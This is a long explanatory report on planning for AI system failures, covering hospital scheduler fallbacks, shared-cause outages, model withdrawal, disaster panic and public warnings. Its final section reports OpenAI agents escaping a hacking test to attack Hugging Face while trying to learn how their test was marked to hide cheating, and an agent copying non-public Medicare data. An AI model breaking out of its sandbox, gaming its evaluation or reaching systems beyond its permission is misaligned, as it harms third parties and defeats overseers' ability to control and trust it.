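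Staff don't always follow a backup procedure when they have one. In 2018 Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched 80,381 reports of safety problems in American hospitals and found 76 that clearly involved an outage of electronic records. In 35 of these, the hospital had no procedure for working without the records or staff had not followed it. Staff had carried out the procedure successfully in 21. Safety reports overstate the failure rate because people rarely file one when everything goes well. Still, many of the problems were basic, such as confusion over which patient a test result belonged to.

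A corrupted scheduler would also spoil the first step, because the latest saved copy of the waiting list would be wrong too. Staff would have to start from a daily copy made before the update and add everyone referred since then.

### Do people forget how to do the work?

When London's ambulance dispatch computers failed in 1992, staff could go back to manual methods because they had used them until that week. Once the hospitals have used an AI scheduler for five years, some of their clerks will never have made a schedule themselves.

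There is some evidence that people's skills fade when they use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

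An experiment with airline pilots suggests that people who rely on automation lose mental skills before manual ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots to fly a simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots' handling of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next step and noticing that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a clerk who can still fill in a paper list may have lost the habit of weighing forty patients against one another.

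People may also stop questioning the system while it is running. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes early findings that dependence on AI weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's results despite contrary evidence.

Hospital staff could stay practiced at scheduling by hand by doing it for one clinic each week and comparing the result with the model's. This would take a few hours, and a large difference might be the first sign of a corrupted update.

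The fallback also needs regular tests, because it can break while nobody is using it. Suppose a paper fallback develops a serious fault once every ten years on average, and staff discover it only at the next drill. By then the fault has existed, on average, for about half the time between drills. With yearly drills, the fallback is therefore out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly drills reduce this to about 0.4%.

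### When should staff change over?

Staff get no signal to switch to paper when the scheduler is corrupted, so the night manager has to compare two harms. Let *p* be the chance that the scheduler is corrupted, *H* the harm a corrupted scheduler would do if left on, and *C* the harm of running on paper. Switching it off does less harm on average when *pH* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

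Suppose a weekend on paper lists would seriously harm two patients through delays and mistakes, and a corrupted scheduler would harm 20. The manager should switch the scheduler off if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is corrupted. If better drills halved the harm of working on paper, that threshold would fall to 5%. A hospital with a good fallback can therefore act on weaker evidence, which matters when nobody can confirm the fault until Monday.

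These numbers are invented, and real planners would have to guess theirs. But they can debate *C* and *H* in advance, so that the manager has only one judgement to make during an incident. They can also reduce *C* by planning a partial changeover, in which staff schedule urgent patients by hand and the model continues to schedule routine appointments. Planners should state in the rule who decides and what evidence she needs before turning the scheduler back on.

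### Two bank accounts

A second computer system needs fewer people than a paper fallback, but it is useful only if it still works when the first system fails. Engineers use a formula from nuclear safety to estimate the chance of losing both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling such failures to Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

Let *Q* be the chance that one system is out of action at a given moment, and β the share of its failures whose cause would also disable the other system. Then the chance that both are out of action is about

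βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. If *Q* is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly 11 times the 0.0001 it would be if the two systems were independent. The shared power supply had the same effect on the two reactor pumps.

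Almost all of that risk comes from the first term, so adding a third system with the same weakness only reduces the total from about 0.00108 to 0.00100. The money would be better spent on reducing β, for example by getting one of the systems from a different supplier.

Bank accounts are a good illustration because *Q* of about 0.01 is realistic for them. According to Dagens PS's *Ilskna kunder*, a British parliamentary committee reported that HSBC had 176 hours of outages in two years, which is about 1% of the time. Suppose that a customer opens a second account at an equally unreliable bank:

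| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance that both are down | Hours without either account in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | About 2 |
| One in ten | 0.0011 | About 19 |
| All | 0.01 | About 176 |

Two brands can easily belong in the bottom row. Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland share a parent company and core systems. IBTimes UK's *Lloyds Banking App Outage Frustrates UK Customers* describes a day when all three stopped working properly from late morning until about one o'clock. The UK's AI minister says he keeps two accounts himself, and Eastern Eye passes on sensible advice for anyone who wants to do the same, which is to check whether the two banks share a licence or technology, choose different card networks, and keep some money in the second account.

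A backup run by a separate company may still fail along with the main system if both rely on the same infrastructure. On 20 October 2026 a power failure hit part of Google's cloud computing region in London. Most services took about six hours to recover, according to AFP's *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026). Customers of Revolut, Lloyds and HSBC, which are separate companies, all had problems. Checking the companies' licences would not have revealed what they had in common. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) reports that the video system for remote court appearances in England and Wales also failed all morning.

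One bank customer could not see a transfer from a relative, and the app's automated assistant told her no incoming payments were pending. She could not tell whether the money was missing or the app was wrong, which was more confusing than a blank screen would have been.

A bank that moves to another cloud company will still have outages, though different ones. IBTimes UK's *AWS Outage Affects Major UK Banks* reported that a fault at Amazon's cloud service had disrupted the Lloyds brands a year earlier. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told AFP that only three companies can handle the needs of large British businesses. A little cash at home may be a better fallback than a third account, because cash and apps fail for different reasons. Bank branches used to be a fallback too, but Flanagan's *What to do if your banking app goes down* points out that widespread closures have left customers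 with fewer physical alternatives.

### Hospitals that share one model

For a corrupted update to a shared model, β is 1. If there is a 1% chance that the scheduler is corrupted at one hospital, there is the same 1% chance that it is corrupted at all of them. If two hospitals had fully independent schedulers, the chance that both were corrupted would be one in 10,000. Separate power supplies and networks would not protect the hospitals from the update.

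Having half the hospitals use a model from another company may offer limited protection, because models from different companies often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 568 questions with known answers. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. One likely reason is that the companies train their models on much of the same internet text. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites other studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and warns that counting suppliers can overstate how independent the models are.

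Planners can't take a value for β from these results, because a correlation between forecasting errors is a different quantity and scheduling is a different task. The results are also about ordinary mistakes, not tampering. An attacker who tampers with one company's update doesn't affect the other company's model, unless both are built on the same underlying model. A second supplier should therefore help a good deal against the Friday night update, but much less against an error that both models could have learned from the same text, such as misjudging which symptoms are urgent.

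*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individual people. A disagreement between two models therefore does not necessarily mean that one is corrupted. For example, one scheduler might put a patient third and another put her ninth when both are working properly. To detect corruption, staff would have to look for a pattern, such as one model repeatedly ranking cancer patients lower than the other does.

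The same review describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared way of scoring people can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off, because the organisations then all make the same mistakes. Each hospital may have a good reason to buy the most accurate scheduler, so only the regional authority is likely to insist that some buy a different one.

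### The night Anthropic withdrew two models

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its two most capable models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

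Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the weakness was minor and that other public models could do the same things. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but that other departments had not formally reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

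Customers had to cope as if a corrupted model had suddenly been switched off, even though both models still did what their users expected and so were not corrupted. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that used the models and disable it or connect it to something else. This could be difficult if a tool had moved to the newest model automatically, because its owner might not know which model it was using. The measure was meant to protect security, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

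Many customers could easily fall back on Anthropic's older models, which were still available. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have reorganised their work around it. But an older model from the same company can become unavailable for the same reason as the newer one. If the order had named every Anthropic model, customers would have lost that fallback the same evening.

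The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days, and for most of that time they had no date for its return. Staff can work extra shifts during a six-hour cloud outage but not for 19 days.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the government withdrew a technology worldwide by secret letter and without warning. Secrecy may be justified if a warning would help an attacker. Officials could still decide in advance how hospitals and power companies will keep operating under such an order. These organizations could have a few extra days to change over if the model is still safe for their purposes, but if it is corrupted, they need a telephone call before it stops.

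### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it was a hosted model. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a hosted model's weights stay on servers the company uses, while customers send requests and receive answers. Companies that resell access have to stop too. The Indian Express reports in *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off the models in every region.

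Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, and copy them. The developer can remove them from its website, but it can't delete copies on other people's computers and may not know who has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore warns that such models "cannot be recalled once released".

| What happens | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
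|---|---|---|
| A government orders its withdrawal | The supplier can cut off everyone within hours | Copies keep running unless their owners obey |
| The supplier sends a corrupted update | Every customer may receive it at once | Owners keep the old version until they install the new one |
| The model was corrupted from the start | The supplier can repair or withdraw it centrally | Each owner has to hear about the problem and replace its copy |
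| The supplier's data centre loses power | The service may stop | Copies elsewhere keep running |

The last row is one reason to value open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that they can make a society more resilient by reducing its dependence on central infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the task, which should be close enough for a temporary scheduler.

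The same independence makes a dangerous model much harder to stop. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Chinese companies released capable open-weight models around the time of the June order. It argues that export controls can gain time but work only on something that "lives in one place".

A downloaded model could be a good fallback for the region's hospitals if they tested it beforehand and ran it on their own computers, where the Friday night update would not reach it. Somebody would still have to install security fixes. They would also need to keep a list of the hospitals that have copies, because if that model turned out to be corrupted too, the region would have to telephone each hospital and ask it to stop using the model.

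## Do warnings about disaster cause panic?

If the region's hospitals replaced their corrupted scheduler with paper, they would also have to decide what to tell their patients. Officials in such cases often say little because they fear causing panic. In July 2026 Angela Eagle, then Britain's security minister, told a House of Lords committee about a planned campaign to help households prepare for emergencies. "We do not want to frighten people," she said, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript the witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct. In November the committee's chairwoman, Jean Coussins, said the government should stop being "squeamish" about the threats. The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) reports that the committee counted malicious AI activity among those threats.

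Evidence can settle part of this disagreement, because researchers have studied how people behave in disasters since the 1950s.

### What counts as panic?

In everyday speech, panic can mean almost any strong fear. Enrico Quarantelli, an American sociologist who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, described it more narrowly in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), as acute fear in which people lose control of themselves and flee without thinking about others or whether fleeing makes sense. Someone who is terrified but walks quickly to the fire exit is not panicking by this description.

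Quarantelli thought people panic only when they believe they may soon be trapped, feel powerless to stop the danger and think nobody will help them. A crowded room that has one exit and is filling with smoke can meet all three conditions. Miners already trapped behind a rockfall usually don't panic, because they have nowhere to run. A leaflet advising people to buy a torch meets none of the conditions.

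People rarely lose control, even in real disasters. Lee Clarke's *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) describes this as one of the strongest findings from five decades of research on scores of disasters. One of Clarke's examples is the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. About 99% of the people below the floors that the aircraft hit survived, which would have been very unlikely if they had fought one another on the stairs.

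John Drury and colleagues (2009) collected accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses of the bombings on London's transport system on 7 July 2005. Many passengers were underground in smoke and darkness, and didn't know whether anyone was coming to rescue them. In these accounts, people often helped strangers and rarely behaved selfishly. Drury's explanation is that shared danger makes strangers think of themselves as a group. Survivors may prefer to remember the kindness, so their accounts probably exaggerate it a little, but the witnesses had less reason to exaggerate.

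Most of this research is about dangers that people can see, such as fires, floods and bombs. A corrupted AI system is more like a poison, because people can't tell whether it has affected them. After a nerve gas attack on Tokyo's underground in 1995, more than 5,000 people went to hospital, and most of them had little or nothing wrong. They had not panicked, since going to a doctor is sensible for anyone who may have breathed in nerve gas, but they overwhelmed the nearest hospitals. Patients who heard about the Friday night update might similarly all telephone the hospital on Monday morning. Hospital planners should therefore be more concerned about handling a surge of calls than about panic.

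### Officials who fear the public

If ordinary people rarely panic, officials who expect them to may do harm by acting on that belief. Clarke and the risk communication researcher Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that people in authority can fear panic, cause it and panic themselves. The term "elite panic" now refers mainly to officials behaving badly because they fear the public.

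After Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, officials and reporters repeated rumours of mass murder and rape among the people sheltering in the city. Most of these rumours turned out to be false or greatly exaggerated. On 31 August the mayor ordered 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looting. Some looting was real, but people were still waiting on their roofs for rescue.

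Withholding information is a less visible form of the same mistake. Under Japan's nuclear safety myth, regulators resisted new precautions partly for fear of making residents anxious. Silence can also erode the trust officials will need later. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 British adults, 52% said they would not trust the government to be transparent about its actions in a crisis, according to Civil Service World's *Survey shows low public confidence in government’s crisis capabilities*.

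The idea of elite panic is easy to overuse. Clarke and Chess offered examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks, but did not estimate how often officials behave this way. An official who spends an hour checking a report before issuing a warning is only being careful. Some officials have also learned from the research. Roger Hargreaves, who runs civil contingencies at the Cabinet Office, told the National Resilience Committee that British guidance had changed since the early months of Covid-19. He said the government had used very simple messages then because it assumed that people would not comply. The guidance now recommends giving the public more information, because people are "far more intelligent consumers" of it than officials used to think.

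### When does a frightening message work?

A warning can also fail without causing panic, if people find it so unpleasant that they ignore it. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, tested this by combining results from 127 papers, which covered 248 separate groups of participants and 27,372 people in all. The studies compared the attitudes, intentions or behavior of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none.

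The table shows the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals vary. The last column converts this difference into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who didn't, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Frightening messages | Difference | Chance of being more persuaded |
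|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 58% |
| With a statement that people can do something about the danger | 0.43 | 62% |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 56% |

Frightening messages help a little, and about twice as much when they also tell people that they can protect themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages backfired on average. More fear seemed to add no benefit beyond a moderate level, and fear worked better for actions people take once than for those they must keep repeating. This suggests that it is easier to persuade people to buy a radio than to replace bottled water every year.

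An older experiment at Yale University suggests why the action matters. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students frightening leaflets about tetanus and urged them to get vaccinated. Only about 3% did. Other students also received a map showing the campus health centre and a suggestion to work out when they could go, and about 28% of them were vaccinated. The students surely knew where the health centre was, but the map helped them turn a vague intention into a plan. Psychologists have also proposed that people who feel threatened first consider whether they can do anything about the danger. If they can, they try to reduce it. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, usually by deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

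Most of the studies in the meta-analysis were about health, and few followed people for long, so their results can't show exactly how a town would respond to a warning about AI. They do suggest that a warning should tell people what to do. "The scheduling system may be compromised" could worry patients without helping them act. "If your urgent appointment has moved since Friday, call this number; otherwise, come as planned" tells the affected patients what to do and keeps most others from calling.

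Eagle's remark to the Lords looks better in this light. *Ετοιμότητα* (2026), a version of an article by Coussins in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, mentions only the part about not frightening people. The minister went on to say that the government wanted to give people practical things to do, which is close to what Tannenbaum and colleagues would recommend. But people also need some idea of what they are preparing for.

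### The "Be Ready" campaign

The British government had good evidence that the public wanted to hear about emergencies. Between February and May 2026 it surveyed 10,791 adults, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) gives the results:

- 42% thought a cyberattack on critical infrastructure was likely to affect their area within two years.
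- 69% agreed that it was important to prepare even for unlikely emergencies.
- 84% thought it important for the government to tell the public about its emergency plans, and 3% thought it unimportant.
- 13% felt that their household was largely or totally prepared.
- 25% thought they could cope for a day at most without power, gas and water.

It is easy to say in a survey that information is important, so the 84% may be less eager than they sound. The questions about past behaviour are more useful. Only 23% recalled any advice on preparing during the previous year. Of those who also remembered where they had seen it, 56% said they had acted on it. So roughly one adult in eight reported both noticing the advice and acting on it. The government's main problem was that few people had heard the advice.

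The "Be Ready" campaign began on 22 October and advises households to keep enough food, water and other supplies for three days. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) describes it as the first stage of a three-year effort, with advertising to follow and more than 500 organisations helping to spread the message. The announcement mentions storms and wildfires but not cyberattacks. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, was more direct, asking how people would cope if their supermarket's payment systems failed. According to Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water*, he wanted them to be "alert but not alarmed" and said no specific threat had prompted the advice.

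Prime Minister Andy Burnham reportedly postponed the launch because it might seem an overly pessimistic start to his time in office. The National attributes this to Bloomberg, so the two should count as a single report. If it is right, the government was more worried about its own image than about alarming the public. Fear of seeming gloomy is an ordinary political motive, and research on panic won't remove it.

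When the advice appeared, no minister was scheduled to speak about it that week, and reporters had learned it was coming only by questioning Streeting at a weapons factory. PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over "Lacklustre" National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) covered the complaints the next day. Eagle had already ruled out sending a leaflet to every household, recalling that people had ridiculed one about nuclear attack in the 1970s. But the Lords committee later recommended a booklet for every home.

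The advice to stock up on essentials drew more ridicule than panic. The Week's *‘Be Ready’* reports that the Treasury minister James Murray laughed when asked on television what he had stored and admitted to having only coffee, while Burnham recommended Twiglets, a savoury snack. Chebaro, in *Stock up on essentials and ‘Be Ready’ because adversity is coming*, called the public's reaction "rather tame". Driscoll (2026), in *Action stations*, describes a similar response to earlier warnings. In March the chancellor suggested that people act before winter to limit their energy bills, but many scoffed, and she retreated to telling them not to panic. In August a wildfire alert sent to phones nationwide drew mostly eye-rolling.

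### Did Sweden's brochure work?

British campaigners often point to Sweden, which in 2024 sent households a new edition of its brochure on what to do in a crisis or war. According to Ta Nea, 82% of people in a survey welcomed the brochure and 63% planned to improve their own preparations. These encouraging answers count against the idea that frank talk about war terrifies people. But Coussins doesn't say in the article who carried out the survey, and planning to prepare is much easier than preparing. A proper evaluation would compare the supplies in people's homes before and after the brochure arrived, ideally with households that received it later as a comparison group.

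Sweden also reintroduced conscription in 2017, so its citizens were used to hearing about war. The same brochure might worry people more in a country where the government had said nothing about war for decades. Ireland sent out a booklet in September 2026 that worried some recipients, according to The Journal's *Do you have a stockpile in case of emergencies?*. Their worry is a small drawback if the advice is useful.

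### Emptying the shelves without panicking

Retailers have a more practical objection to public warnings. The week before the launch, Jim Bligh of the British Retail Consortium told a parliamentary committee that panic buying was "quite easy to generate" if the government told people to buy a particular product. Many British shops had run out of toilet paper and pasta in March 2020.

However, people can empty a shop even when each of them behaves reasonably. The campaign recommends three litres of drinking water per person per day, or nine litres for three days, according to Outlook India's *Is Britain Preparing For A Major Crisis?*. Suppose the shops in a town of 10,000 people usually sell 7,000 litres of bottled water a week and keep 14,000 litres in stock. If a quarter of the residents follow the advice exactly, they will buy 22,500 litres more than usual.

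| When they buy it | Extra sales per week | Increase over normal sales |
|---|---|---|
| All in one week | 22,500 litres | 321% |
| Over four weeks | 5,625 litres | 80% |
| Over a year | About 430 litres | 6% |

In the first case the shops run out, even though nobody has bought too many bottles. Shoppers who then see the bare shelves have a good reason to buy whatever is left, which makes the shortage worse. In the last case the extra demand would barely affect the shops' stock. The figures for the town are invented, but something similar happened in 2020. The market research company Kantar estimated that only about 3% of people buying dried pasta bought extraordinary amounts. Most of the extra demand came from people who added a few items or went shopping more often.

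This is a better reason for a gradual campaign than fear of panic. The government could spread the demand further by asking people to add one item to each weekly shop, or to fill clean bottles from the tap. But if the campaign doesn't reach people, they won't stock up. If an emergency then comes, they will all go to the shops on the same day.

Within days of the launch, retailers reported higher sales of beans, soup and radios. Ross and Wootton-Cane report in *Londoners worst prepared for emergency as Britons urged to stockpile* that the average cash machine withdrawal reached a record £106.20 one Friday. The director of strategy at LINK, which runs the cash machine network, called this "a bit more cash than we'd expect". Almost a quarter of people told the polling company YouGov that they had bought supplies for a stockpile in the past month. These reports describe higher sales, not widespread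 shortages. Ross and Wootton-Cane also cite a survey in which a third of Londoners admitted they had done nothing to prepare.

Some people can't follow the advice to prepare for emergencies. LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds* describes a YouGov survey of more than 1,000 parents for a climate campaign group. It found that 29% would struggle to afford three days' supplies, rising to 45% in households with incomes under £25,000. In the government's own survey, 23% didn't know how to prepare and 18% lacked the space, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Hanelere yapılan 72 saatlik acil çağrı engele takıldı*. A rush to the shops is hardest on families who can't afford to buy early, because they may find nothing left when they need it. In the survey of parents, 79% wanted the government to publish a plan for keeping food available in an emergency.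 Such a plan would also calm the rush, since people who expect more deliveries have less reason to buy everything today.

### A second bank account

On 2 December 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, gave the public much more specific advice. He told BBC radio that he had two bank accounts and that others might consider doing the same, in case a cyberattack or technical fault cut them off from their money. Downing Street said this was his personal view, not government guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026). Two days earlier, ministers had told Parliament about an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions' computers, which they believed had involved AI.

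The AI minister's advice to open a second bank account was fairly ordinary. Nikhil Rathi, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, had asked newspaper readers in October whether they had more than one account. In a survey for Kroo Bank, which has an interest in people opening accounts, 47% of adults already did. The public criticism in ITPro's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* is that many people struggle to keep a reasonable balance in one account, and that the advice is ironic. A security specialist said it made her "chuckle" that, after trillions spent on AI, citizens should go back to keeping some cash.

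Narayan's remark gave people a plausible danger and a simple action that they need to take only once, as a good warning should. It also came with reassurance that British banks were among the best protected in the world. The official reply weakened it, because people heard that a minister thought the precaution sensible and that the government did not endorse it, with no explanation of the difference. If officials thought a second account would help, they could have said so and added the necessary detail about banks that share systems; otherwise, they should have said why it would not. An ordinary outage was more likely than a cyberattack to stop someone's card from working, as the BBC pointed out, so the government could have given the advice without mentioning AI.

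### The American outages of November 2026

In November a series of failures disrupted daily life in the United States. Microsoft had a day-long outage, some people couldn't use Apple Pay, banking services had problems, and aviation officials briefly grounded flights nationwide. Matthews reports that officials had no evidence that the failures were coordinated or malicious. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior cyber official at the FBI, called the week "a mixture of attacks and outages" and said that companies sometimes test software updates less thoroughly when they release them quickly. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, said companies hurry because delaying an update leaves them exposed to attackers who are using AI.

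Some Americans started buying emergency supplies. KJZZ's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma*, a story from the broadcaster NPR, describes a Costco store in Utah with only a few boxes of generators left. An emergency radio sold out on Amazon two days after a maker of survival videos mentioned it, and he said the price of military-style ready meals had doubled. The evidence for what NPR calls panic buying is weak. It comes mostly from people who make such videos, and Costco did not answer when NPR asked about its sales. A customer who buys a radio after a week of failures has not lost control of herself, though she may pay too much for something she doesn't need.

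According to NPR, people were already worried when the Pentagon announced that it was preparing major bases to work without outside power or supplies. The announcement showed that the armed forces took a long power cut seriously, but it gave households nothing to do. The federal government did advise households to keep food, medicine and cash at home, among other things. Many people instead turned to video makers such as Krystal Christensen, who has more than 400,000 followers and subscribers and told them not to panic buy. Nobody can say whether better official communication would have prevented the rush. But the outages had already made people anxious, so keeping quiet about the risks could not have kept them calm.

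Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA under President Biden, told NPR that people should prepare for the dangers where they live, because one list doesn't suit everybody. The same applies to AI failures, since a patient who depends on a regional scheduler needs a telephone number, while a shopkeeper needs a way to take cash.

### Are Americans panicking about AI?

Polling shows that many Americans already worry about the most extreme failures of AI. Quinnipiac University polled adults across the country in September 2026, after public warnings from people in the industry. Its release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%).

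In another poll, conducted online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, the research company Public First asked 2,064 adults how likely the worst case was. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* adds these up to 63% and sensibly warns against treating majority opinion as a guide to the real odds. The 17% may be too high, since some people answer online surveys carelessly. The figures from the two polls are not directly comparable, because people can be concerned about a danger they think is very unlikely.

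The Cato Institute cites the Politico figures as evidence of "panicked sentiment" that is already shaping policy. Neither poll measured panic in Quarantelli's sense, because answering a question about extinction involves neither flight nor loss of control. The institute has a better argument if it means that frightened voters may support bad laws, but the policies people chose were fairly moderate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that people preferred slowing development to stopping it.

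It is too late for a government to keep people calm by hiding its plans for AI failures if they already know about the danger. Most of these people have not heard what to do if the hospital's scheduling system or their bank becomes unreliable.

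## Why do companies and governments keep failure scenarios private?

Fear of panic is only one reason to keep quiet about a failure. On the Monday after the Friday night update, the scheduler's supplier would also worry about lawsuits and lost customers, its engineers about the confidentiality terms in their contracts, and the health minister about the next day's headlines. Without lying, each could wait for clearer facts and leave patients unaware of the failure.

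In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems several times. Enough dates are now public to show who waited and for how long.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when the agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the worst of the attack to 11–13 July. The victim told the public first:

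- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19–20 July:** An internal alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI said so publicly.
- **29 July:** Hugging Face published a technical account.
- **5 August:** OpenAI staff described the events at a security conference.
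- **26 August:** OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page review.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) repeats an embarrassing detail from the conference talk: OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that they no longer worked. OpenAI therefore wasn't hiding anything in the first week, and it went public within about a day of finding the evidence.

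The less flattering facts came out later. In the August report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several such signs and that the agents had also reached other outside systems. The independent reviewers found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was marked, so that they could hide their cheating. News reports had wrongly said they were looking for the answers, which they already had a way to produce.

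OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, and it did not reply when Forlini's magazine, Fortune, asked about them.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In the second case, OpenAI knew that one of its agents had caused a breach and waited to disclose it. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and copied non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the official response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) shows that the story was public by 24 September.

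| Period (Australian dates) | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | OpenAI and, once they had read its email, a growing number of officials |

OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office heard only on the 19th. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early that month, but Altman didn't mention the breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, OpenAI said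 he had not yet heard of it, although others in the company had.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He added that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI benefits from an innocent explanation, but this one is consistent with the mailbox it chose. By the time of the hearing the company had changed its practice, and it told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, so the earlier 29-day delay was evidently not technically necessary.

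### Legal liability

A company that reports a failure may give evidence to the people it harmed. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. OpenAI faces little legal risk in the Medicare case. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news story, reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation. The Australian government is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents.

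A harsh version of that offence could make companies less open, because a company that expects to be prosecuted for whatever it finds has a good reason not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare access only because it searched its own records, and by October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search. Kwon accepted that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

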